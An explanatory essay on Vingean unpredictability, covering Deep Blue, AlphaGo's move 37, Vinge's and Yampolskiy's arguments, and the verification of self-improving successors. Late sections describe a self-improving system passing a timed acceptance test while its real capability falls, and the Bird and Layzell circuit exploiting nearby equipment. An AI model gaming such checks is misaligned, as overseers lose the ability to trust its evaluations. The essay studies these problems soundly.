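# Vingean unpredictability in narrow superhuman AI systems

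## What Vingean unpredictability means, and where the idea came from

Vingean unpredictability means that as a system becomes more skilled, we become less sure what it will do next but more sure where it will end up. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It was the first machine to beat a reigning world champion over six games, according to Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. Deep Blue's programmers could not say where it would move in a given position. If they had been able to, they could have played those moves against Kasparov themselves. But they knew it would pick whichever move its calculations scored highest, and they expected moves picked that way to win games.

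Murray Campbell, one of the programmers, described the experience in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006). When the machine played a move that looked plainly wrong, the team would get upset, assume a bug and investigate, only to find that any other move would have lost or badly worsened the position. Campbell added that this happened more often as the programs grew stronger, until a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug".

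Explaining Deep Blue's moves afterwards was not much easier than predicting them. Deep Blue had lost an earlier match to Kasparov in February 1996, and three weeks later the team gave an interview to Scientific American, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Campbell attributed the difficulty to the size of the search, some 20 billion moves. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the machine's predecessor, added that the engineers could see only one line of the search. He also said the machine might behave differently if they restarted it on the same position, because its processors worked in parallel. Yet when the interviewer asked whether it was just a matter of time before Deep Blue beat Kasparov easily, everyone in the room nodded.

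Deep Blue's programmers knew that it was trying to win, but it was much less certain whether it was good enough to beat Kasparov. It won the 1997 rematch narrowly, by 3½ points to 2½. Most experts had expected Kasparov to take at least four of the six points, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the two matches. The team's own forecasting record was mixed too. In 1990, Hsu, Campbell and two colleagues published a graph that many readers took as promising a playing strength well above Kasparov's by 1992, which the machine did not reach. Campbell protested that readers had skipped the qualifications.

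### Two kinds of prediction

Action-level prediction is forecasting which move, design or step a system will choose, while outcome-level prediction is forecasting the result it will reach, such as winning, without saying how.

People routinely predict outcomes without being able to predict the steps that lead to them. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of being driven to the airport by a friend through a city he does not know. At each junction he cannot tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took a completely different route.

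The same essay gives a sharper example from chess, in which Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster whom Yudkowsky calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he can find. He would therefore make the same guess for both, and his belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who wins.

Vingean unpredictability differs from noise. A player who moves at random is also hard to predict, but Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Expected Creative Surprises* that a surprising move from such a player is good news for the opponent, since it is probably a blunder. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, it is bad news, because that player has probably seen something the opponent missed.

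Ignorance of a stronger player's next move is never quite total. Yudkowsky can guess, for example, that Kasparov will not allow a checkmate in one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that smarter systems cannot be predicted precisely and consistently, but he grants in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that statistical guesses can still beat chance. Predictions of individual actions can therefore be more or less accurate, and researchers can measure this with a move-match rate, the share of positions in which a predictor names the move the stronger player chooses.

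Vingean unpredictability requires a rich domain, one too large or too poorly understood for anyone to know the best choice in every situation. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a child can learn to play it perfectly and no machine can play better than that. Chess is rich for most of a game, but not once few pieces remain. Deep Blue had databases with the exact result of every position of five or fewer pieces, and in those positions anyone with the same tables could tell which moves preserved the result.

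### Wiener, Samuel and Vinge

The worry is older than Deep Blue. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in *Science* in May 1960. His article's subtitle was a warning that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that person had not foreseen.

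Wiener considered a machine's speed as important as its skill. He allowed that people might in principle understand any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but they could not stop it if they understood only after it had finished. He imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games with badly written rules, and wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival. The factory owner could have predicted that his machine would make a great many bottles, but his instructions left out the need to stop when they would no longer sell.

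Arthur Samuel wrote the checkers program at IBM. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play a better game than the author of its program. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, but not their relative importance. He nevertheless disagreed with Wiener, and replied to him in *Science* in September 1960. In the extracts at Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer laid down. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

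Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about checkers than this suggests. Samuel did not deny that his program found moves he would have missed. His claim was about aims, which are easy to specify completely in a board game. Wiener's factory does harm while carrying out its owner's stated intention exactly, so Samuel's point about where intentions come from does not really address that example. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, Samuel's program had reached only amateur level around the 1970s. A system can surprise its author if it plays better than the author, even if other people can still beat it.

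Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist for whom the idea is named, met the same difficulty in fiction. He wanted the sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!" to be about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected his attempt, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI alignment, opens with Vinge's recollection of the letter.

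Vinge's Law, in Yudkowsky's wording, is that fictional characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Authors can work around this by introducing a tool three chapters before it saves the hero, spending months on a puzzle that the hero solves in seconds, or simply declaring that a clever-sounding plan works.

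Vinge's Principle holds that in domains too complex for perfect play, a less capable predictor cannot foresee exactly what a more capable agent will do. As with Deep Blue's programmers, anyone who could name the moves could play them. The version in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies to a predictor working without machine aid. A reader's comment beneath the entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's move exactly by carrying out all of its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but at one position a second, 20 billion positions would take more than 600 years. A predictor with a good enough computer can do better. Campbell remarked in 2005 that newer chess programs, given enough time, could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had played. Vingean unpredictability therefore always depends on the particular predictor and its tools.

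### How a game program picks its move

Search means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. In 1996 Deep Blue examined every sequence up to 12 ply (a ply is one move by one side) and followed some further. It then scored the positions it reached with an evaluation function, a formula that by 1997 used perhaps 8,000 board patterns. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in their own account of the machine, credit the victory to fast, massively parallel search, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

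Human players look at far less because they dismiss most moves at a glance. Campbell called these habits censors. He said they work nearly all the time but occasionally rule out a move that a player should have considered. Deep Blue had no censors, and many of its startling moves were ones that human players would have wrongly dismissed.

A policy network gives a program something closer to a person's first impression of a position. It is a neural network, a very large adjustable formula, that gives each possible move a probability without looking ahead. Go programs like DeepMind's combine it with search. The program starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network considers probable, moves that have turned out well so far and moves it has hardly tried. It then estimates the chance of winning at the end of the line and records that estimate for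 every move in it. It repeats this thousands of times and then typically plays the move it has explored most. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 1%. The program will explore the 60% move more at first, but if the few lines it tries through the 1% move keep ending well, it will explore that move more and may play it.

The network can learn its probabilities from human games or from self-play. In the first case, engineers show it positions from recorded games and adjust it until it gives high probability to the moves people played, which makes it a predictor of human players. In self-play, the program plays against itself, and the adjustments depend on which moves its own search favored and which side won. Both methods are old. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes how Samuel's program already combined search with an evaluation learned from self-play and could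 also learn from human games.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and in 2016 it beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. The match is best remembered for an unexpected move, the 37th of the second game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) reports that within three days of starting, it could beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. A program that learns without human examples would probably be harder for humans to predict, though it might also rediscover moves they already play.

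### Turning strength into a forecast

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, calculated from past results. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For a player who is 400 points stronger, d is −400, the power of ten is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The weaker player gets the remaining 0.09. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player about 0.76, which agrees with Campbell's rule of thumb that a computer rated 3,000 would score 75% of the points against a champion near 2,800.

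The formula also corrects a simplification in the usual description of Vingean unpredictability, because it shows that as a program improves, a player's confidence in the result first falls and then rises, and is lowest when the two sides are equal. A club player rated 1,800 has an expected score of 0.91 against a program rated 1,400, 0.50 against an equal, 0.09 against one rated 2,200, and about 0.003 against one rated 2,800. Campbell, a strong amateur who once won the championship of Alberta, experienced this change as chess computers improved. His first one, in the 1970s, was "pitiful", but by some time in the early 1980s the machines had passed him, and he felt there was no hope against them in open, tactical positions.

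An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so a score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Campbell thought that a grandmaster who made no mistakes in a game would probably draw it however strong the computer was, so in chess the safest forecast about a much stronger machine is that it will not lose. Ratings come from past games, so they are a guide to future games only if conditions stay much the same.

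### Narrow systems, AI services and general agents

Deep Blue was a narrow system, meaning that it handled a single kind of task. Its action space, the set of things it could do, was the legal moves on the board. The team even decided whether to accept draws, because a program that rated its position as better would have refused every offer and played on for hours in positions that any grandmaster knows are drawn.

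The engineer Eric Drexler defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a program that translates a document within a minute and then stops is a service. A system can be both narrow and a service, because "narrow" describes the range of tasks it does and "service" describes the limits on each task. A general agent pursues many kinds of goals with many kinds of actions. For example, a language model with access to a computer can write files, send messages or spend money, and no set of rules lists all its possible actions. Drexler thinks that collections of services could do most of what people want from general agents.

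Predicting the outcome is nearly enough for safety in chess, because the result is all anybody cares about. But Wiener's factory owner correctly predicted the outcome and still went bankrupt. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability rules out perfectly safe AI but leaves room for safer AI, since people can still predict some things about the systems they design.

Yampolskiy writes that the developers of a general AI are in "exactly the same situation" as Deep Blue's developers, knowing the system's goal but not the steps it will take to reach it. That may well be right about individual actions, but the possible results of a narrow system's actions are easier to predict. The worst an unforeseen move by Deep Blue could do was lose a game of chess, while nobody can list in advance everything that could result from the actions of an agent with a bank account and an internet connection.

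## The theoretical argument that predicting a player means matching it

Vinge's Principle rests on a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that the weaker of two chess players can name the stronger one's move in every position. The weaker player could then play those moves and get the same results as the stronger one against any opponent, so the two would be equally strong. This contradicts the assumption that one is weaker, so there must be at least one position in which the weaker player cannot name the stronger one's move.

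Two equally strong players can still be poor at predicting each other's moves, because many positions offer several good moves and players have different preferences. Yudkowsky points out that predicting every move of a stronger player would take more than that player's skill at chess. The predictor would also have to foresee the player's mistakes, which requires knowing how the player thinks.

### What the argument takes for granted

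The argument assumes that the predictor makes exact predictions in every position, in time and without a machine's help, and that the domain is rich. If one of these assumptions fails, a weaker player may be able to predict a lot.

A weaker player can predict most of a stronger player's moves without contradicting the argument. Suppose the weaker player names each move correctly 90% of the time, and that each guess is independent of the others. The chance of naming every move in a 40-move game is then 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. At 99% per move it is still only about 67%. One wrong move can lose a game, so a player can have a high move-match rate and still be much weaker. The argument shows only that a weaker player's rate must be below 100%, and how far below has to be measured.

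The assumption about time matters because chess games are usually timed. Someone who needed a year to work out each of Deep Blue's moves could match it in a game without a clock, but would lose on time in an ordinary game. The reader who objected beneath Arbital's entry that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper also doubted whether Deep Blue was better than people at chess or only faster. That is a fair question about the word "better", but it makes little difference to prediction, because a forecast is useless if the program has already moved.

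Engineers can predict a program's moves more easily by running a copy of it than by working them out with pencil and paper. This is consistent with the argument, because a person with a copy of Deep Blue plays as well as Deep Blue. Running a copy also lets an engineer look at a move before deciding whether to allow it. But engineers learn only what the program does in the positions they try, and the copy takes as long to run as the original. Because Deep Blue used parallel processors, a second run might also have produced a different move.

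The argument does not apply to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), because anyone who knows the game can play as well as the machine. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that this holds only as long as the machine cannot act outside the game. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can verify such a program from its source code, and calls it "fully controllable, explainable and safe". Even here, we may not be able to predict the exact moves, because all nine openings lead to a draw with best play and a perfect program might choose any of them. We can still be sure that it will not lose, because we can work out the game ourselves without having to trust the program's skill.

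### RandomBlue

We can say something about how a game will end even if we cannot say where Deep Blue will move. A thought experiment about a player called RandomBlue helps explain why.

You could forecast Deep Blue's play by assigning a probability to every legal move before each of its turns. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and a person who knows nothing about chess might give each of them 5%. This forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% probability happen 5% of the time, because exactly one of the 20 moves will be played. A player called RandomBlue could then pick each move at random using your probabilities. Your forecasts for RandomBlue and Deep Blue would be identical in every position, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

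To see where the difference comes from, suppose that one of the 20 moves wins, the other 19 lose, and you don't know which is which. Deep Blue finds the winning move and plays it. You would give each move a 5% probability against either player, but Deep Blue wins every time and RandomBlue wins one time in 20. If the game requires two such choices in a row, RandomBlue wins one time in 400. You know that Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good, but you can't include this in a list of probabilities for single moves.

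A reasoner who could work out every consequence of what they knew would see which move wins and assign it a probability of 100%. Logicians call this ability logical omniscience, and nobody has it. We can be more certain of the result of a game than of the moves because we can judge how good a player is without being able to do the player's calculations.

The same reasoning explains why a surprising move should be judged differently depending on who plays it. Suppose you are 90% sure that one obvious move is the best, and you divide the other 10% equally among the remaining 19 moves, which gives each about 0.5%. If RandomBlue plays one of those 19, the chance that it is the best move is still about 0.5%, so it is probably a mistake. But suppose the player is a program that finds the best move 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating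 a probability on new evidence, then puts the chance that the surprising move is the best at about 66%.

The figure falls quickly for weaker programs. If the program finds the best move only half the time, its surprising move has about a 9% chance of being the best. A surprise should therefore raise our estimate of Deep Blue's position only to the extent that we already trust Deep Blue. This matches Murray Campbell's experience at IBM, where strange moves turned out to be good more often as the programs grew stronger.

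Yudkowsky imagined a version of RandomBlue that draws its moves from his own probabilities for Kasparov. He thinks it would play worse than he does, because he plays the best move he can see, while the random player makes that move only some of the time. If Kasparov supplied the probabilities for his own moves, the random player would be much stronger, because Kasparov would put most of the weight on good moves. If somebody could assign 100% to the move Deep Blue chooses in every position, RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict a player's moves perfectly could therefore play as well as that player, as Vinge's Principle holds.

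### Kasparov, Mr. G and the pinball

Yudkowsky uses the example of Kasparov and Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster, to ask what it means to believe that somebody is intelligent. He makes the same guesses for both men's moves, but he argues that his belief that Kasparov is better is more than disguised ignorance. Because of it, he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. There are a vast number of these, so the forecast is vague, but it can still be wrong. If Mr. G won most of their games, Yudkowsky would have to give up the belief.

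To make this forecast, he has to know that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at chess. In the airport example, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. An outcome-level prediction can fail if any of these is false. For example, a friend who has secretly decided to go to the beach will use the same skills to drive there instead of to the airport.

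One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared Kasparov to a pinball machine. Nobody can calculate the ball's path off all the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. The reader argued that since gravity is not a genius, an unpredictable path to a predictable end is no reason to be impressed.

This pattern does not prove intelligence, because a thermostat shows it too. If you set one to 20 degrees, you can forecast the room's temperature for the next month, but you cannot say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

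But we predict the pinball and Kasparov in different ways. If you knew the probability of every possible bounce, you could simulate the ball bounce by bounce and find that it nearly always falls into the hole. If you simulated a chess game using your probabilities for Kasparov's moves, you would be simulating the random player, and it would lose. To get the right result, you have to add that Kasparov chooses his moves in order to win. A chess player will also give up a queen to force checkmate, whereas water does not run uphill so that it can run further down later. A blocked pinball stays stuck, but if the police close the road to the airport, the friend takes another one.

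The thermostat is a harder case, because it responds to obstacles. If you open a window, it keeps the heating on for longer. An outcome-level prediction seems to be justified when a process keeps correcting its course towards a known end, whether or not the process is intelligent. Intelligence affects how many kinds of obstacle the process can overcome. A thermostat can deal with an open window but not a broken boiler.

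Pinball also illustrates a kind of unpredictability that no amount of skill can remove. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analysed a simplified game in which the ball bounces between three round discs of radius R = 2 cm, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, the point where it hits a disc is off by an angle of at least d/R, and the direction in which it bounces away is off by twice that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R, or 5d, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error that starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disc. Nobody can aim or measure more finely than the width of an atom, so nobody, however intelligent, can predict the ball's path beyond that point.

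This limit is the same for everyone, whereas Vinge's Principle concerns the gap between a particular predictor and a particular player. It also restricts how well anyone can predict outcomes, because even the best player cannot be sure of a result that depends on the bounces. Professional pinball players succeed partly by avoiding the chaotic parts of the board and staying in situations they can predict. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and bring it back.

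### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

Yampolskiy applies Vinge's Principle to machines that are generally smarter than people. He begins his proof by supposing that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

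This is the chess argument with "smart" in place of "strong at chess". Strength at chess is a matter of the moves a player makes, so two players who make the same moves are equally strong. It is less clear that a person who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is equally smart, because the proof depends on a definition of "smart" that he never gives. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such proofs, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark the result as proved but not rigorous and question the definition of "superhuman". They also accept that the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions precise enough to be useful, and they ask how much predictability would be enough.

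So the proof shows that a person without machine aid cannot name every decision of a superintelligence in advance, but not how many they could name. Anyone can predict a cooperative superintelligence's answer to two plus two, for example. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. That is doubtful even in chess, where Yudkowsky makes the same guesses for Kasparov as for Mr. G and may well be wrong about equally often, though Kasparov is further above him in skill.

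Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This does not follow from the proof without the further premise that a system is safe only if people can predict each of its actions. That premise is false, because an unpredictable system can be safe if every action available to it is acceptable. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves, for example, but every legal chess move is harmless. Predictable systems can also be dangerous, as Wiener's bottle factory shows.

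He also appeals to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for telling whether every possible program will behave in a given way. But people can still verify particular programs, as he accepts for noughts and crosses.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is more plausible for the system that worries him most, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Nobody could list everything such a system might do, let alone check that all of it was harmless. In the 2020 paper he argues that where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety", so merely safer AI is not enough. But then the size of the action space and the stakes support his conclusion, and the proof adds little. No bridge, aircraft or medicine is 100% safe either. The disagreement is over whether people could ever accept a small remaining chance of extinction, and a proof about prediction cannot settle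 that.

### Predictions that survive

Other writers have asked what people could still predict about machines much smarter than themselves. Several were answering a bolder claim than Vinge's Principle, which Vinge made in 1993, that creating superhuman intelligence would put an "opaque wall across the future", beyond which things were completely unknowable. In 1998 a number of researchers and writers replied in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*.

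The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that if nobody could know anything about that future, nobody could tell what today's actions would lead to, and so nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought some predictions were fairly safe, for example that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing agents would obey some of the regularities of economics. He also thought a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it and the technology to reshape the world to suit them, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly where the world would end up.

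Deep Blue's programmers reasoned the same way when they expected it to win because they had built it to win. The weakness of this reasoning is that it assumes we know the system's goal. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only if its creators made a serious mistake. If such mistakes are common, the prediction is unreliable. He also conceded that knowing the goal might not help us predict much. For example, if a superintelligence aimed to create as much pleasure as possible, we might not be able to calculate what the resulting universe would look like.

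Michael Nielsen, a physicist, replied that we can predict the future without being certain of it, as long as we have reason to think some possibilities more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Nielsen mainly suggested using what we already know to rule possibilities out. Relativity gives us strong reasons to think that no machine will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved, from principles familiar since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and there may be many more such limits to discover. But Nielsen doubted that anyone could say much about how politics and society would develop. His method also leaves many dangers open, since a machine that obeys the laws of physics can still do enormous damage.

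Vinge had compared people faced with superhuman minds to goldfish faced with people. The economist Robin Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can and have already learned a good deal about minds in general. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually into a fog, "as usual", rather than end at a wall. Hanson seems right about general features, such as what a mind is trying to do. But Vinge's Principle rules out only predicting particular moves, and his argument does not help anyone do that.

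Research on cellular automata gives some mathematical support to the idea that an unpredictable process can have predictable general features. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a rule that updates each cell based on its own value and the values of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules produce patterns so complicated that there seems to be no quicker way to find out what happens after a million steps than to run every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible.

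The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simplified versions of all 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a new rule that would correctly predict those values. They succeeded for 240 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but if you divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether all three cells are 1, a very simple rule predicts the blocks' values.

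The result is weaker than it sounds because nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible, though it may be. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules proved irreducible, and its easily predictable feature was trivial: the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it afterwards. So an irreducible process can have predictable features, but they may not be the ones we want to know about. In chess, the easiest thing to predict about Deep Blue's games happens to be who wins, which is also what people care about.

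### Unpredictability without superior skill

Vinge's Principle doesn't account for every unpredictable system, because in some games a good player has to be unpredictable on purpose. Suppose there is $100 in the pot at the end of a hand of poker, and a player bets another $100, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent has to pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If a third of such bets are bluffs, calling wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 otherwise, so it breaks even on average. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can do better by always folding, and if the player bluffs more often, by always calling. The player therefore needs to bluff at the right rate without revealing which bets are bluffs, and the simplest way to do this is to choose at random.

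Poker programs such as Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built and which beat professional players at six-player poker in 2019, calculate a probability for each of their options and then pick one by chance. A stronger program could predict Deep Blue's moves, but nobody can reliably predict a random choice, and not even Pluribus can predict its own move before the draw. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with the right probabilities will not lose on average, even to an opponent who knows them exactly. With six players there is no such guarantee.

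A system can also surprise people because it considers options that they do not. Arbital calls a system cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. The usual reason, described by Vinge's Principle, is that the system is smarter than they are. But a system can be less competent than a person overall and still find solutions that the person would never have considered. According to Arbital, most stories about algorithms doing surprising things are of this kind.

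Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell that used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated random variation and selection. The algorithm was set to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified the signals of nearby computers. Nobody would call the algorithm a better engineer than the people who set it up. It had no theory of how an oscillator should work, and it tested its designs on a real board in a room full of other equipment. Soares and Fallenstein note that it would not have found this solution on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant. A surprising move by Deep Blue would be a good sign about the move, but this surprise was not a good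 sign about the circuit, which depended on computers that happened to be nearby.

Arbital uses the term "strong uncontainability" only for systems that know facts we do not, so that we would not recognise their strategies as good even if we saw them in advance. People in the 11th century could have understood a plan to cool a house with river water, but not a drawing of an air conditioner. By this standard chess programs are not strongly uncontainable, since people know all the rules and can play through a strange move to see why it works.

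The room for such surprises depends on the domain. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's contributors, who compare chemistry with human psychology. We understand chemistry well enough to be confident that nobody, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. We understand psychology much less well, and people have often found surprising ways to influence one another, so a smarter system would probably find more. When people do not know all the rules of a domain, they may fail to foresee the kind of outcome as well as the particular action.

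### Approving a design without knowing what it will do

Under Vinge's Principle, anyone who builds a system more capable than themselves has to decide whether to switch it on without knowing what it will do. An AI system that designs its own successor or rewrites its own code faces the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. They point out that the designer cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because a designer who could do that would already be as capable as the successor. They compare verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with verifying an artificial general running a whole war.

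An agent that cannot predict its successor's actions can still reason about how the successor chooses them. Deep Blue's programmers could not say "it will move the rook", but they could say "whatever move it plays, its calculations will have scored that move at least as high as any other". Arbital describes this as letting the successor's actions appear only "inside quantifiers", meaning words such as "any" and "every". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes the aim as trusting a future self to pursue our goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. People do this whenever they make a rough plan and leave the details for later. Standard decision theory has trouble describing this kind of trust because the theory assumes logical omniscience.

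It is surprisingly difficult to prove that a successor AI system can be trusted. Suppose an AI system is considering a successor that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the system has to infer that an action is safe from the fact that the successor has proved it safe. If both use the same rules of proof, the system has to assume that everything those rules can prove is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed that if a set of rules can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. An AI system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

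One way around it is for the successor to use weaker rules than its designer, but then every generation has to reason with weaker rules than the last. Researchers have also tried changing the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two new ones that avoid this. Another option is to require only approximate trust in the successor over a limited period, as in the self-improving system described in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). According to *Embedded Agency*, the existing results apply only to limited kinds of decision-making, such as looking for an acceptable option instead of the best one.

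In practice, engineers usually run tests to decide whether to accept a new version of a system. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a new version that contains a copy of the test and runs it on itself. This version behaves badly if the test would accept it and well if the test would reject it, so the test is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the test does not help, and keeping the test secret only makes its failures harder to find.

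A time limit defeats this trick, because the new version would have to run the whole test inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows. The test can then be completely reliable about what a system does within the limit, but not about what it can do with more time. Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong even without the trick. In their example, a program solves all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. The next version solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all. It scores 1, and the test accepts it. Each later version solves one more task quickly and fails one more. After five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, as someone who expected it to rise with every update would have predicted, but the number of tasks the program can solve without a time limit has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating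 the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

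## Match records: move 37 and other surprising moves

The most famous surprising move by a machine came in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second of AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol. Lee, who had won 18 international titles, had predicted a landslide victory but lost the first game. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo did it on the fifth line, which by conventional teaching gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

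Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, put the stone on his display board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had relayed the move wrongly. He later called the move "creative" and "unique", according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. An Younggil, another professional, called it "rare and intriguing" and Lee's reply "exquisite". Lee spent 12 to 15 minutes on that reply, depending on the account, out of his two hours for the game. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

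The spectators could not foresee the result either. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reported that professionals could not tell which player was ahead, although AlphaGo's own estimate had favoured it since about halfway through. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, admitted that his team were not very confident towards the end because the commentators kept changing their minds.

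The commentators were partly judging AlphaGo by the wrong standard. People tend to judge a Go position by how many points one side is ahead, but AlphaGo chose moves by its estimated probability of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Its 167th move in the same game looked like an obvious mistake that gave Lee a chance. An suggested that such a slack move might be better understood as "a declaration of victory". Someone who knew how AlphaGo chose its moves could have predicted that it would give away points when it was well ahead, but not which points.

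### What "one in ten thousand" measured

After the match, Google announced that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". People often leave out "by a human". Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, gives the figure as the chance of the move "being used", which could easily mean the chance that AlphaGo would use it.

Sarah Dean, who teaches machine learning at Cornell, explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that the figure came from the policy network, which DeepMind had trained to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. It therefore estimates how often such players would choose the move in that position. Lee and other top professionals might have chosen it more or less often. According to Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015, thought that no experienced player would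 ever have chosen it.

There were about 325 empty points at the time, so a person choosing one at random would have picked AlphaGo's move about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate was about 30 times lower, so it had learned that people avoid moves of this kind. But the probabilities of many unlikely moves add up. If the network had given 300 of the empty points a 1 in 10,000 chance each, their combined chance would be 3%, and a person who faced a hundred such positions would play one of these moves about three times. Most of them would be blunders. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and good.

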